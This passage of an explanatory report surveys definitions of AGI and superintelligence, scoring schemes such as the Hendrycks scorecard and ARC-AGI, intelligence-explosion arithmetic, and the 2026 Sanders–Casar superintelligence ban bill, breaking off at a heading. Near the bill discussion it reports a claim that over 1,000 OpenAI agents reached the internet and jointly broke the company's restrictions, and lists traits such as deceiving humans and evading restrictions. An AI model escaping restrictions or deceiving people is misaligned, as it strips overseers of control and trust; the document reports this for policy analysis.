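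Morris and colleagues did not supply a test for AGI. They said a benchmark should include the ability to learn new skills and to know when to ask for help, and should keep gaining new tasks, but they did not specify which tasks belong on it or what share of them a system must pass. They expected the share to be very high but below 100%, since individual people don't perform consistently at everything either. Showing that a system has *not* reached a level is easier, because a tester only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't.

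*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several families of definition, praises the scheme for making generality explicit and being clear about autonomy. It objects that the scheme has no settled procedure for revising the levels or choosing the benchmarks, and that those decisions remain tied to the laboratory that wrote it. The scheme also measures generality more crudely than performance, with only two values, narrow and general. A system that did half of all cognitive tasks superbly and failed at the other half would fit neither category well. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) uses several grades of generality instead.

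### Ten abilities from human intelligence tests

Psychologists have spent more than a century working out which abilities make up human intelligence. They give many people many different tests and look for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The leading summary of the results, the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, has general intelligence at the top, a set of broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests given to individuals now follow it to some degree.

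Hendrycks and colleagues used this theory to define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The group of 33 includes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of claims about it. They chose ten broad abilities and gave each a weight of 10%. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), they left out six physical or sensory abilities, such as smell and touch, from a standard list of sixteen. They then scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

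| Ability (10 points each) | Example | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | What happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding a fact in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Algebra, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unfamiliar rule | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Putting nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
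| Long-term memory storage | Remembering yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Rotating a shape mentally | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, hearing rhymes | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, reacting and moving a pointer quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Most of the improvement was in reasoning, mathematics, hearing, vision and handling text. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories and zero out of four points for avoiding invented facts.

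Companies can partly hide a weakness like this. A model that can't store memories can instead reread a long record of earlier work, and a model that misremembers facts can search the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that rereading takes a lot of computation and won't work for tasks that depend on weeks of accumulated experience. Burnell and colleagues, however, think that testers should evaluate the whole system with its built-in tools, because that is what people use. They admit that a model will then seem to become more intelligent when somebody improves its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

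The scorecard specifies kinds of task, and graders use the best tests available to decide whether a system can do them. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers, but two graders could reach different totals. The pass mark is also higher than the definition suggests. A score of 100% requires mastery of everything on the list, and Hendrycks and colleagues say it represents a "highly proficient" person, not merely somebody with a degree, so many graduates would presumably fall short.

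The website of Hendrycks and colleagues' project lists results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% is therefore a poor guide to the systems of late 2026, which are several generations newer. Someone would have to grade the newer systems to see how the scores have changed, especially the zero for memory storage.

A newer scheme from Google DeepMind, with Legg among its authors, uses a different list of ten abilities. Burnell and colleagues include attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), but don't treat mathematics or speed as separate abilities. They call for private tests, independent checks, and people who take the same tests under the same conditions. They would compare systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least a secondary education, a lower standard than the skilled adults in the 2023 levels. Each system would get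 a profile showing the percentage of these people it outperforms on each ability. They have not yet scored any real system, because there aren't good tests for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

Burnell and colleagues do not set a pass mark for AGI, but they say a system that beats the median person on all ten abilities is likely to do well in many real situations. That is a higher standard than matching the median person, because probably well under half of people would meet it. If the abilities were unrelated, only (1/2)^10, or about one person in a thousand, would be above the median on all of them. The true share must be higher, because people who are good at one ability tend to be good at others.

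### Adding up the scores

Any definition based on several abilities needs a rule for combining them. Imagine a system that scores 100% on nine abilities and 0% on the tenth, say long-term memory storage. Three simple rules are the average, the minimum (the lowest of the ten scores) and the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root:

*G* = (*s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*₁₀)^(1/10).

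The average is 900/10 = 90%. The minimum is 0%, and so is the geometric mean, because multiplying anything by zero gives zero. If the pass mark were 90%, this system would count as an AGI under the average but not under the other two rules. The table shows how the scores change as the system's weakest ability improves, with an evenly balanced system for comparison.

| Scores | Average | Minimum | Geometric mean |
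|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 100%, one at 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Nine at 100%, one at 1% | 90.1% | 1% | 63% |
| Nine at 100%, one at 10% | 91% | 10% | 79% |
| Nine at 100%, one at 50% | 95% | 50% | 93% |
| All ten at 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The first and last systems have the same average, although the first forgets everything and the last has no serious weakness. Their geometric means differ, but the geometric mean jumps from 0% to 63% when the weak ability improves by one point, which may be due to just one lucky answer.

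Hendrycks and colleagues use the average but give almost the same warning about it. They write that a system scoring 90% with no memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the total. They count only 100% as AGI, and under any of these rules a system reaches 100% only if all ten scores are 100%. The choice of rule therefore can't change whether they count a system as AGI, but it can greatly change how close the system seems to be.

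Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, showed how much by rescoring GPT-4 and GPT-5. The paper uses a family of means with an adjustable exponent *p*:

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*₁₀ᵖ)/10)^(1/*p*).

At *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. At *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even further, and as *p* falls without limit it approaches the minimum. GPT-5 scores 58% with the average (Fourati's figure is one percentage point above the published total), 16% with the geometric mean and 0% with the harmonic mean. GPT-4 scores 27%, 0% and 0% respectively.

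GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage, so its geometric mean is really 0%. Fourati got 16% by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number, so that a single zero wouldn't make the whole mean zero. The result depends on the number chosen, and one a million times smaller would give about 4%.

Fourati's preferred measure averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%. Fourati points out that 24% is much closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a hard reasoning test on which its best version scored about 18%. This is weak support because the percentages are on unrelated scales and there are only two models to compare. The better argument is that abilities depend on one another, so a severe weakness in memory limits what a system can do with its reasoning.

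Which rule to use depends on the purpose. The average works well for tracking progress from year to year, because an improvement in any ability raises it. It also makes sense where people or other software can compensate for a system's weaknesses. The minimum is the right rule for anyone who claims that a system can match people in every ability, or who plans to use it unsupervised in a job that needs every ability. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) takes this approach. It scores a system by its worst result in each family of abilities and requires that score to pass a threshold in every family. But the minimum is a poor measure of progress, because it rises only when the weakest ability improves. The geometric mean is a reasonable compromise for comparing systems with uneven abilities, as long as no score is at or very near zero.

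### Learning efficiency and the ARC-AGI tests

A scorecard measures what a system can do, but not how it acquired those abilities. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, a software engineer who created the Keras programming library, argued that skill alone is therefore a poor measure of intelligence. With unlimited training data, developers can make a system as skilled at a task as they like, but it may fail when the task changes. Chollet instead defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills.

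The full definition uses algorithmic information theory, a branch of mathematics that measures information by the length of computer programs. Leaving out the details, it comes to something like this:

intelligence ≈ the average, over a range of tasks, of generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience).

Generalisation difficulty is how far a task goes beyond what the system has already encountered. Prior knowledge is what the system starts with, and experience is the practice it gets. A system therefore counts as more intelligent if it masters less familiar tasks, or masters the same tasks with less prior knowledge or experience. On this view, a system is intelligent relative to a specified range of tasks, such as those human beings can learn.

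Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, to test this. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes it as a set of 1,000 handmade puzzles, some of which Chollet kept hidden so that nobody could train a system on them. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids made of coloured squares. In every pair, the left grid might contain blue loops and the right grid the same loops filled with red. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require no language or schooling, only ideas close to those people seem to be born with, so that people and machines start with roughly the same prior knowledge.

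The puzzles were hard for AI for years. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the AGI debate, the best result had barely passed half by the end of 2024. Models that reason at length before answering then came close to solving the whole set, and the ARC Prize foundation released harder versions. *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether high scores on the original set show that models have acquired the rules behind the puzzles. A model that has acquired a rule should be able to reuse it in closely related problems, as well as produce the one grid the puzzle asks for.

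ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with 135 of the small games described earlier. The human baseline is 100%. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, a set of personal notes written a few weeks after the two models came out. In September, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness.

The games come closer to Chollet's definition than the grids did, because a player who needs fewer moves gets a better score. But the score covers only part of the formula's denominator. It includes the moves a model makes during a game, which count as experience, and leaves out the vast amount of text, code and practice problems the model learned from beforehand, which also belong in the formula as prior knowledge or experience. A model could therefore learn a new game as quickly as a person but need far more preparation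 to be able to do so.

Chollet's view also shows how much a scorecard's result depends on its weights. He sees learning as close to the whole of intelligence, but it accounts for at most 15 of the 100 points in the scorecard from Hendrycks and colleagues. Ten of those points are for storing new memories. The other five are for working out unfamiliar rules, which is half of the ten points for on-the-spot reasoning.

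### Whether the word means anything

These definitions differ so much that some people think we should drop the term. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued in June 2025 that "AGI" has no agreed meaning and that it serves the people who use it. A company can tell investors that AGI is close and tell governments that AGI needs special treatment, and no one can check either claim. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects conflicting definitions. One requires AI to do everything better than the smartest humans, while Marcus asks only for flexibility, resourcefulness and reliability comparable to ours.

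OpenAI's statements support the objection. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. By August, he was saying that the term was not useful, according to Goldman (2025) in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*. Huxiu notes that in the days around Astra's launch in September 2026, three of the company's leaders gave different answers about whether it had reached AGI. Altman said that OpenAI was not quite there but would have an internal system worth calling AGI by the end of the year. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said that it was 80% of the way, and Brockman welcomed everyone to the AGI era. Altman also told a podcast that week that AGI was "a very poorly defined term" and "like an irrelevant marketing term", according to Hermes (2026) in *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era*, a post on a personal blog.

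In June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving defended the term "AGI". He argued that any destination with loose boundaries becomes vaguer as we approach it, but that this doesn't make it unreal. Someone travelling from Edinburgh to London doesn't need to know exactly where London begins. Two passengers on the outskirts might disagree about whether they have arrived, but that wouldn't mean that London doesn't exist or that its name was useless when they bought their tickets.

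This seems right as a reply to the claim that AGI means nothing. In 2001 no system was anywhere near satisfying any of the definitions, so the term was precise enough to guide research, and the differences between the definitions mattered little in practice. They matter now because some systems satisfy some of the definitions but not others. We should expect more confusion about the word if AI has been getting closer to what it describes.

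But the analogy works only if the definitions all point to roughly the same place. Outperforming people at most paid work, having no weak ability and learning new skills efficiently may turn out to go together, as they more or less do in people. If they don't, a system could fully meet one definition while being far from meeting another, and "AGI" would name a direction, like "north", rather than a place that someone could say they had reached. Irving's reply also doesn't address the other half of Bender and Hanna's objection, that the term is convenient for people who would rather not say exactly what they mean by it, which could be true even if it refers to something real.

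## What does "superintelligence" mean, in research and in law?

The idea of superintelligence is older than the terms "AGI" and "transformative AI". In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far outdo even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) recounts his conclusion that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. Good added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

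Whether there would be an explosion depends on how long each redesign takes. Suppose that each generation of machines does research *s* times as fast as the one before, but that each further improvement takes *h* times as much work. The time per generation then changes by a ratio *r* = *h*/*s*. If the first redesign takes a time *T* and *r* is below 1, all the redesigns together take

*T* + *Tr* + *Tr*² + … = *T*/(1 − *r*).

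If research becomes three times as fast with each generation while the work doubles, *r* is 2/3. If the first redesign takes 12 months, the second takes 8 and the third just over 5, and the infinite series adds up to 36 months. If the work triples while research only doubles in speed, *r* is 1.5, and each redesign takes 50% longer than the last.

Good's argument shows that the machines could keep improving, but not that *s* is larger than *h*. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, mostly researchers at Google DeepMind, describe a similar race between acceleration and rising difficulty. They think the difference between the two is hard to measure reliably at the start, when people would most like to know it. They also point out that growth of this kind in nature usually meets a limit and levels off long before it becomes infinite.

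### Bostrom's definition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the word "superintelligence" with a 2014 book of that name. He defines it as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all ...". El Louadi and Ben Romdhane list scientific creativity, social skills and general wisdom among those domains. The definition doesn't specify how the intellect works or whether it is conscious.

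Bostrom described three forms that a superintelligence could take:

- A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, organised so well that the group vastly outperforms any existing mind or organisation across many general domains.
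- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, perhaps in the way that people are smarter than chimpanzees.

Bostrom expected that any one of these could eventually build the others. Some would be easier to recognise than others, though. Once a system could do everything a person can, anyone could confirm that it was fast by timing it. Superior quality would be harder to confirm, because people might not be able to judge the best answers.

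Superhuman skill in one field does not count under this definition, and Genewein and colleagues explicitly exclude AlphaGo and AlphaFold. The exclusion makes sense because Good's intelligence explosion needs a machine that can design machines, which a chess program can't do. But by the same reasoning, a system that was superhuman only at AI research could start an intelligence explosion without meeting Bostrom's definition. Anyone mainly worried about the explosion therefore has reason to watch for that skill as well as for superintelligence.

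### From AGI to the theoretical limit

Genewein, Shane Legg and colleagues place AGI and superintelligence on a single scale of intelligence. On this scale, AGI performs near the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. They equate it with the Competent level in the scheme of Morris and colleagues, although that level is more demanding. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many things, because current models already are. In their view, current models lack generality.

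One definition of superintelligence requires a system to outperform large groups of experts, working together, at virtually all tasks. For example, if tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, roughly a whole research field or a large corporation, spent ten years on one problem, a superintelligence would reliably do better within a year. Under this definition, a system that only matched individual experts at everything would fall between AGI and superintelligence.

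The imaginary experts may use only the technology of 2010. Without a limit like this, the human standard would rise whenever people got better tools. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it to do the task. Genewein and colleagues also considered calling a system superintelligent once adding a large group of people to it no longer improved its performance. They rejected this partly because people could keep improving their own work with AI, which might set the threshold even higher.

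At the top of the scale is universal AI, the theoretical limit of intelligence. It comes from a measure that Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, another member of the group, published in 2007. They wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply to any agent, human or not, and they settled on how well the agent does on average across every task that a computer could pose:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E.

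- π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing actions on the basis of what has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game, a maze or a simulated office. It responds to the agent's actions and hands out rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate, with rewards scaled so that the total never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
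- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, defined as the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's intelligence.

In an invented example with only three environments, complexities of 2, 4 and 6 bits give weights of 1/4, 1/16 and 1/64.

| Agent | Reward at 2 bits | Reward at 4 bits | Reward at 6 bits | Score |
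|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.016 |
| Generalist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.164 |
| Perfect agent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.328 |

The specialist plays the hardest game perfectly, as AlphaGo nearly does, but the mediocre generalist scores ten times as much.

Nobody can calculate the real score, even with faster computers. Finding K(μ) would require running every shorter program to see whether it simulates the same environment. Some of those programs never finish, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify which ones. The sum also includes infinitely many environments, but that is a smaller problem because the weights shrink so quickly that one could ignore most of them.

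The measure gives very little weight to complex tasks. An environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹, and most of the tasks people care about are surely more complex than that, so skill at medicine or law would barely affect the score. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure complexity, and there is no neutral choice. Genewein and colleagues suggest that one could restrict the measure to tasks of present or future human interest, though some of the theory's proofs would be lost. They use the score as a reason to think of intelligence as a continuum, on which AGI and superintelligence are regions without sharp boundaries, rather than as a literal measurement.

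Hutter's AIXI is the hypothetical agent that gets the highest possible score. It considers every program that could have generated its observations, gives more weight to shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected reward across all of them. AIXI is impossible to compute, so real systems could approach its score but not reach it. Genewein and colleagues add that even a superintelligence could not learn more from a given amount of data than AIXI could, and that it would be subject to the laws of physics.

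### "Powerful AI" and "personal superintelligence"

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, avoids both "AGI" and "superintelligence". His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* instead uses "powerful AI" for a system that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It could do anything a person can do through a computer and work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. Millions of fast copies of it would make up the "country of geniuses in a data center" mentioned earlier.

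A single copy of powerful AI would be well above Genewein and colleagues' threshold for AGI but below their threshold for superintelligence. All the copies together might qualify. If the rival team has 30,000 experts, they would do 300,000 expert-years of work in ten years. A million copies at ten times human speed would do ten million expert-years of work in one year, about 33 times as much. But this assumes that the work can be split among a million workers. If each step depends on the one before, extra copies add nothing, and a tenfold speed-up only just fits ten years of work into one. If the problem requires slow physical experiments, the extra speed may not help much either. So whether powerful AI would be a superintelligence depends largely on how well the copies cooperate and what they are working on.

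Companies also use "superintelligence" in ways that have little to do with these definitions. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone, which would help people achieve their goals, create things and be better friends. He contrasted this with plans to use superintelligence centrally to automate all valuable work. The phrase describes who would have the AI and what it would be for, but not how capable it must be. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, has spoken of "medical superintelligence", which, like AlphaFold, would be superhuman in one field.

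President Donald Trump uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Trump said in September 2026 that the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake" and that he would call the technology superintelligence instead.

### Claims that the "singularity" has begun

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. The series of redesigns described above has one when *r* is 2/3, because the number of generations would grow without limit before the 36 months were up. Writers on AI borrowed the word for the outcome of an intelligence explosion. Genewein and colleagues note that people now use it for any very rapid progress in AI, even if no quantity becomes infinite.

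In the summer of 2026, several industry leaders said that the singularity had begun or was close. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying "We are now, like, in the singularity". Elon Musk, who had been making the same claim since January, added that AI was "already superhuman at many things". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind more cautiously said we were "in the foothills". Amodei prefers the term "the AI exponential".

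Axios describes the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. That could happen without superintelligence. In Good's account, the ultraintelligent machine comes first and the explosion follows, whereas Altman and Musk think the acceleration has started with systems that are superhuman only at some things.

Some evidence supports the modest version of this claim. In November, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026). But one doubling is compatible with either value of *r* in the earlier example. It shows that AI speeds up AI research,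 but not that the speed-up will outpace the growing difficulty of the work. Axios reported that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure, so nobody had closed the loop that Good described.

### Does superintelligence already exist?

Some people think superintelligence has already arrived. The essay *Superintelligence is already here, today* notes that people regarded fast calculation and a good memory as marks of intelligence until computers excelled at both. Computers were already contributing to research in the 1970s, when mathematicians used one to prove the four-colour theorem by checking a huge number of cases. Machines have since learned to read, converse, program and do mathematics. The essay argues that a system combining these human skills with a computer's speed and memory is already more than human.

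Today's models have real advantages over people. Genewein and colleagues point out that these models can take in several books in seconds, have memorised large parts of the internet, and can be copied exactly, with everything they have learned. They also list results from 2025 and 2026. Besides the Navier–Stokes proof mentioned earlier, AI systems produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, helped translate a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. In mathematics, at least, it would be hard to find a group of people who could have matched that output in the same time.

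The usual objection is that AI is still worse than people at some things. The essay answers that chimpanzees have better working memory than people and rabbits have better hearing, yet we still consider people smarter than both. This is a fair point, and Bostrom's "virtually all" allows a superintelligence to be bad at a few things.

But AI systems still rely on people to choose worthwhile problems and check much of the work, whereas people do not need chimpanzees to finish their projects. AI systems are also less reliable than a competent employee on many ordinary tasks. These gaps affect nearly every kind of work, so they are too widespread to count as a few exceptions.

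Speed and memory alone cannot make up for this. Bostrom's speed superintelligence must already be able to do everything a human mind can do, and speed multiplies that ability. If a system can't do a task at all, running it a thousand times faster won't change that. Speed helps most where answers are easy to check, because the system can try many times and keep whatever works. Examples include proofs that a computer can verify, translated software with a set of tests, and security flaws that a tester can reproduce. This probably explains why AI's most impressive results are concentrated in such fields. Speed helps much less with running a school or negotiating a treaty, where results are harder to check.

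The essay is right that people have repeatedly redefined intelligence to exclude whatever machines had just learned to do. But Good's definition of superintelligence has not changed since 1965, and current systems do not meet it. They seem to be superhuman in a growing number of fields, whereas AlphaGo was superhuman only at Go.

### A call for a ban

These distinctions matter more when somebody proposes to ban superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. The statement describes AI companies' goal as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which is close to Bostrom's definition. A March 2026 draft bill on data centres (Office of Sen.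 Bernie Sanders, 2026) quotes the signatories' call for a prohibition that is "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, as well as "strong public buy-in".

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is stricter because its ban would be permanent. Breaking the ban would also be a crime, punishable in some cases by up to 20 years in prison. The bill therefore needs a more precise definition of superintelligence than a public appeal does, because people need to know what a criminal law forbids.

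The bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. Their early September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill they introduced on 23 September covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The table compares both versions with the other definitions.

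| Definition | Compared with | Margin | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good's ultraintelligent machine | Any person, however clever | Far better | All intellectual activities |
| Bostrom's superintelligence | Humans | Greatly better | Virtually all domains |
| AGI in Genewein and colleagues | Median person | Equal | Most cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence in Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of experts together | Better, in a tenth of the time | Virtually all tasks |
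| Amodei's powerful AI | Nobel Prize winner | Smarter | Most relevant fields |
| Statement on Superintelligence | All humans | Significantly better | Essentially all cognitive tasks |
| The Act, early September summary | "Human" performance | Equal is enough | A broad range |
| The Act as introduced | "Human" performance | Any improvement | Most domains or tasks |

If "human" performance means that of a median person, the early version would have banned what Genewein and colleagues call AGI, and the later version bans anything slightly better. On that reading, both thresholds are far below what researchers call superintelligence. They would be much higher if "human" meant the best human, but lawyers might then have to argue about who qualifies.

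The Act also covers any system capable of planning and carrying out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This part of the definition doesn't require general ability, so in principle it would apply to a system that could only design and release a pandemic pathogen.

### "Precursor" traits and today's AI

The most sharply criticized part of the Act concerns what it calls a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason, a libertarian magazine, reports that the bill defines this as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six of them. The first is the ability "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. The bill would ban anyone from developing,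 possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these characteristics, including inside a company.

Reason objects that this would outlaw systems that already exist, and its best evidence comes from the sponsors. When they announced the bill, they warned that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers. If that is true, today's models have at least two of the forbidden traits. It is debatable whether doubling the pace of progress counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the word "automate" has no such qualifier. The criminal penalties cover both reckless and intentional violations, so a developer who misjudged a vague term could be at risk.

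The sponsors might reply that covering existing systems is not a mistake, because if developers are already losing control, a ban that applies only to finished superintelligence would come too late. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes over 1,000 OpenAI agents that found their own way onto the internet and worked together to break the company's restrictions, and says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all promised to stop or delay development if their systems became too dangerous, and the sponsors think none of them has done much to keep that promise. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), Sanders asks whether people really want to develop something that could act independently of human control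 once it became smarter than humans. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI.

This is a serious argument for regulating dangerous abilities now, but a weaker one for calling them precursors of superintelligence. Automated AI research fits that label well because Good's intelligence explosion depends on it. Deceiving people fits badly, since a poker program that bluffs well also deceives people, and few people would call it a precursor of superintelligence. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs, but the list, read literally, could cover many systems that neither sponsor seems worried about.

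The Act has a separate rule for its temporary pause, which would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and clear rules. Stan reports that the pause covers systems trained with 10²⁵ or more computing operations. This threshold is much easier to check than a comparison with human ability, but the amount of computing used in training is a weak indicator of what a system can do. By outside estimates, GPT-4 had already passed the threshold in 2023. The threshold also becomes less strict over time as training methods improve. Genewein and colleagues estimate that improvement at about a factor of three a year, so in a little over two years developers could use fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train a system that needs 10²⁶ today.

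The Act has little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress, Cappelletti reports. In November Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. The narrower bill would focus on the trait most closely tied to an intelligence explosion, but its drafters would have to say how much human involvement is possible before the process no longer counts as self-improvement. The original bill uses the term once and does not define it, according to Reason.

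*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that a British bill also seeks a ban. In the US Senate, the Republican Josh Hawley introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would have the Department of Energy test advanced systems before anyone decided what to prohibit, giving officials results to use when debating where the legal line should be. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and the models themselves on request, or pay at least $1 million a day. The department would assess whether systems could reach "artificial superintelligence" or escape human control, and would propose responses, possibly including nationalisation.

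## Does artificial general intelligence already exist?

AGI is a lower standard than superintelligence, and some researchers think AI met it years ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig made that case in the 2023 Noema article *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They compared the language models of the day to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now considered the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by today's standards, but people could program it with loops and conditional instructions, which made it general in a way that earlier machines were not. The two expected AI to improve as computers did after ENIAC, but thought it already had the key property, generality.

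For computers, though, "general-purpose" has a precise meaning. With enough time and memory, ENIAC could have carried out any calculation that a modern computer can. Nobody has shown anything like this for language models. If a model from 2023 couldn't solve a hard problem in an hour, running it for another year probably wouldn't have helped.

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) make a more careful argument in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026. The four researchers, who work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science, conclude that current language models are generally intelligent by reasonable standards.

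### The argument from behaviour

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Much of their case consists of rejecting requirements that people add to this definition, four of them according to Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego. They argue that a general intelligence doesn't have to be perfect, because even specialists make mistakes in their own fields, or master every kind of task, because no person does. It also doesn't have to work like a human brain or outdo people, which would make it a superintelligence.

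That leaves breadth, which means ability in many domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth, which means doing well in them. A pocket calculator has depth without breadth. Chen and colleagues admit that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but think we can recognise clear cases without one, and that human beings are the clearest.

They sort the evidence into three levels:

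- The Turing-test level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert level requires gold-medal results at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They think the best language models had reached the Turing-test and expert levels by early 2026. They don't require the superhuman level for AGI, because hardly anyone reaches it.

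Chen and colleagues argue that behaviour counts as evidence of general intelligence because it is the only evidence we have about one another. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best accounts for what we observe. If a stranger solves an olympiad problem, fixes a program and writes a decent short story, general intelligence explains all three better than luck or memorised answers. Each unrelated ability makes the rival explanations less likely. Chen and colleagues want the same evidence to count equally for a machine. As Chen put it, "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

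This is a strong argument against double standards, but its weak point is the phrase "almost all". Olympiad medals show that a system can do some very hard tasks, not that it can do nearly all ordinary ones. We can safely make that inference about people, since anyone who wins a mathematics medal can also form new long-term memories. But on the scorecard by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. Evidence that would be enough to show general intelligence in a person may therefore not be enough for a machine, and asking for more need not be prejudice.

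### What the Turing test measured

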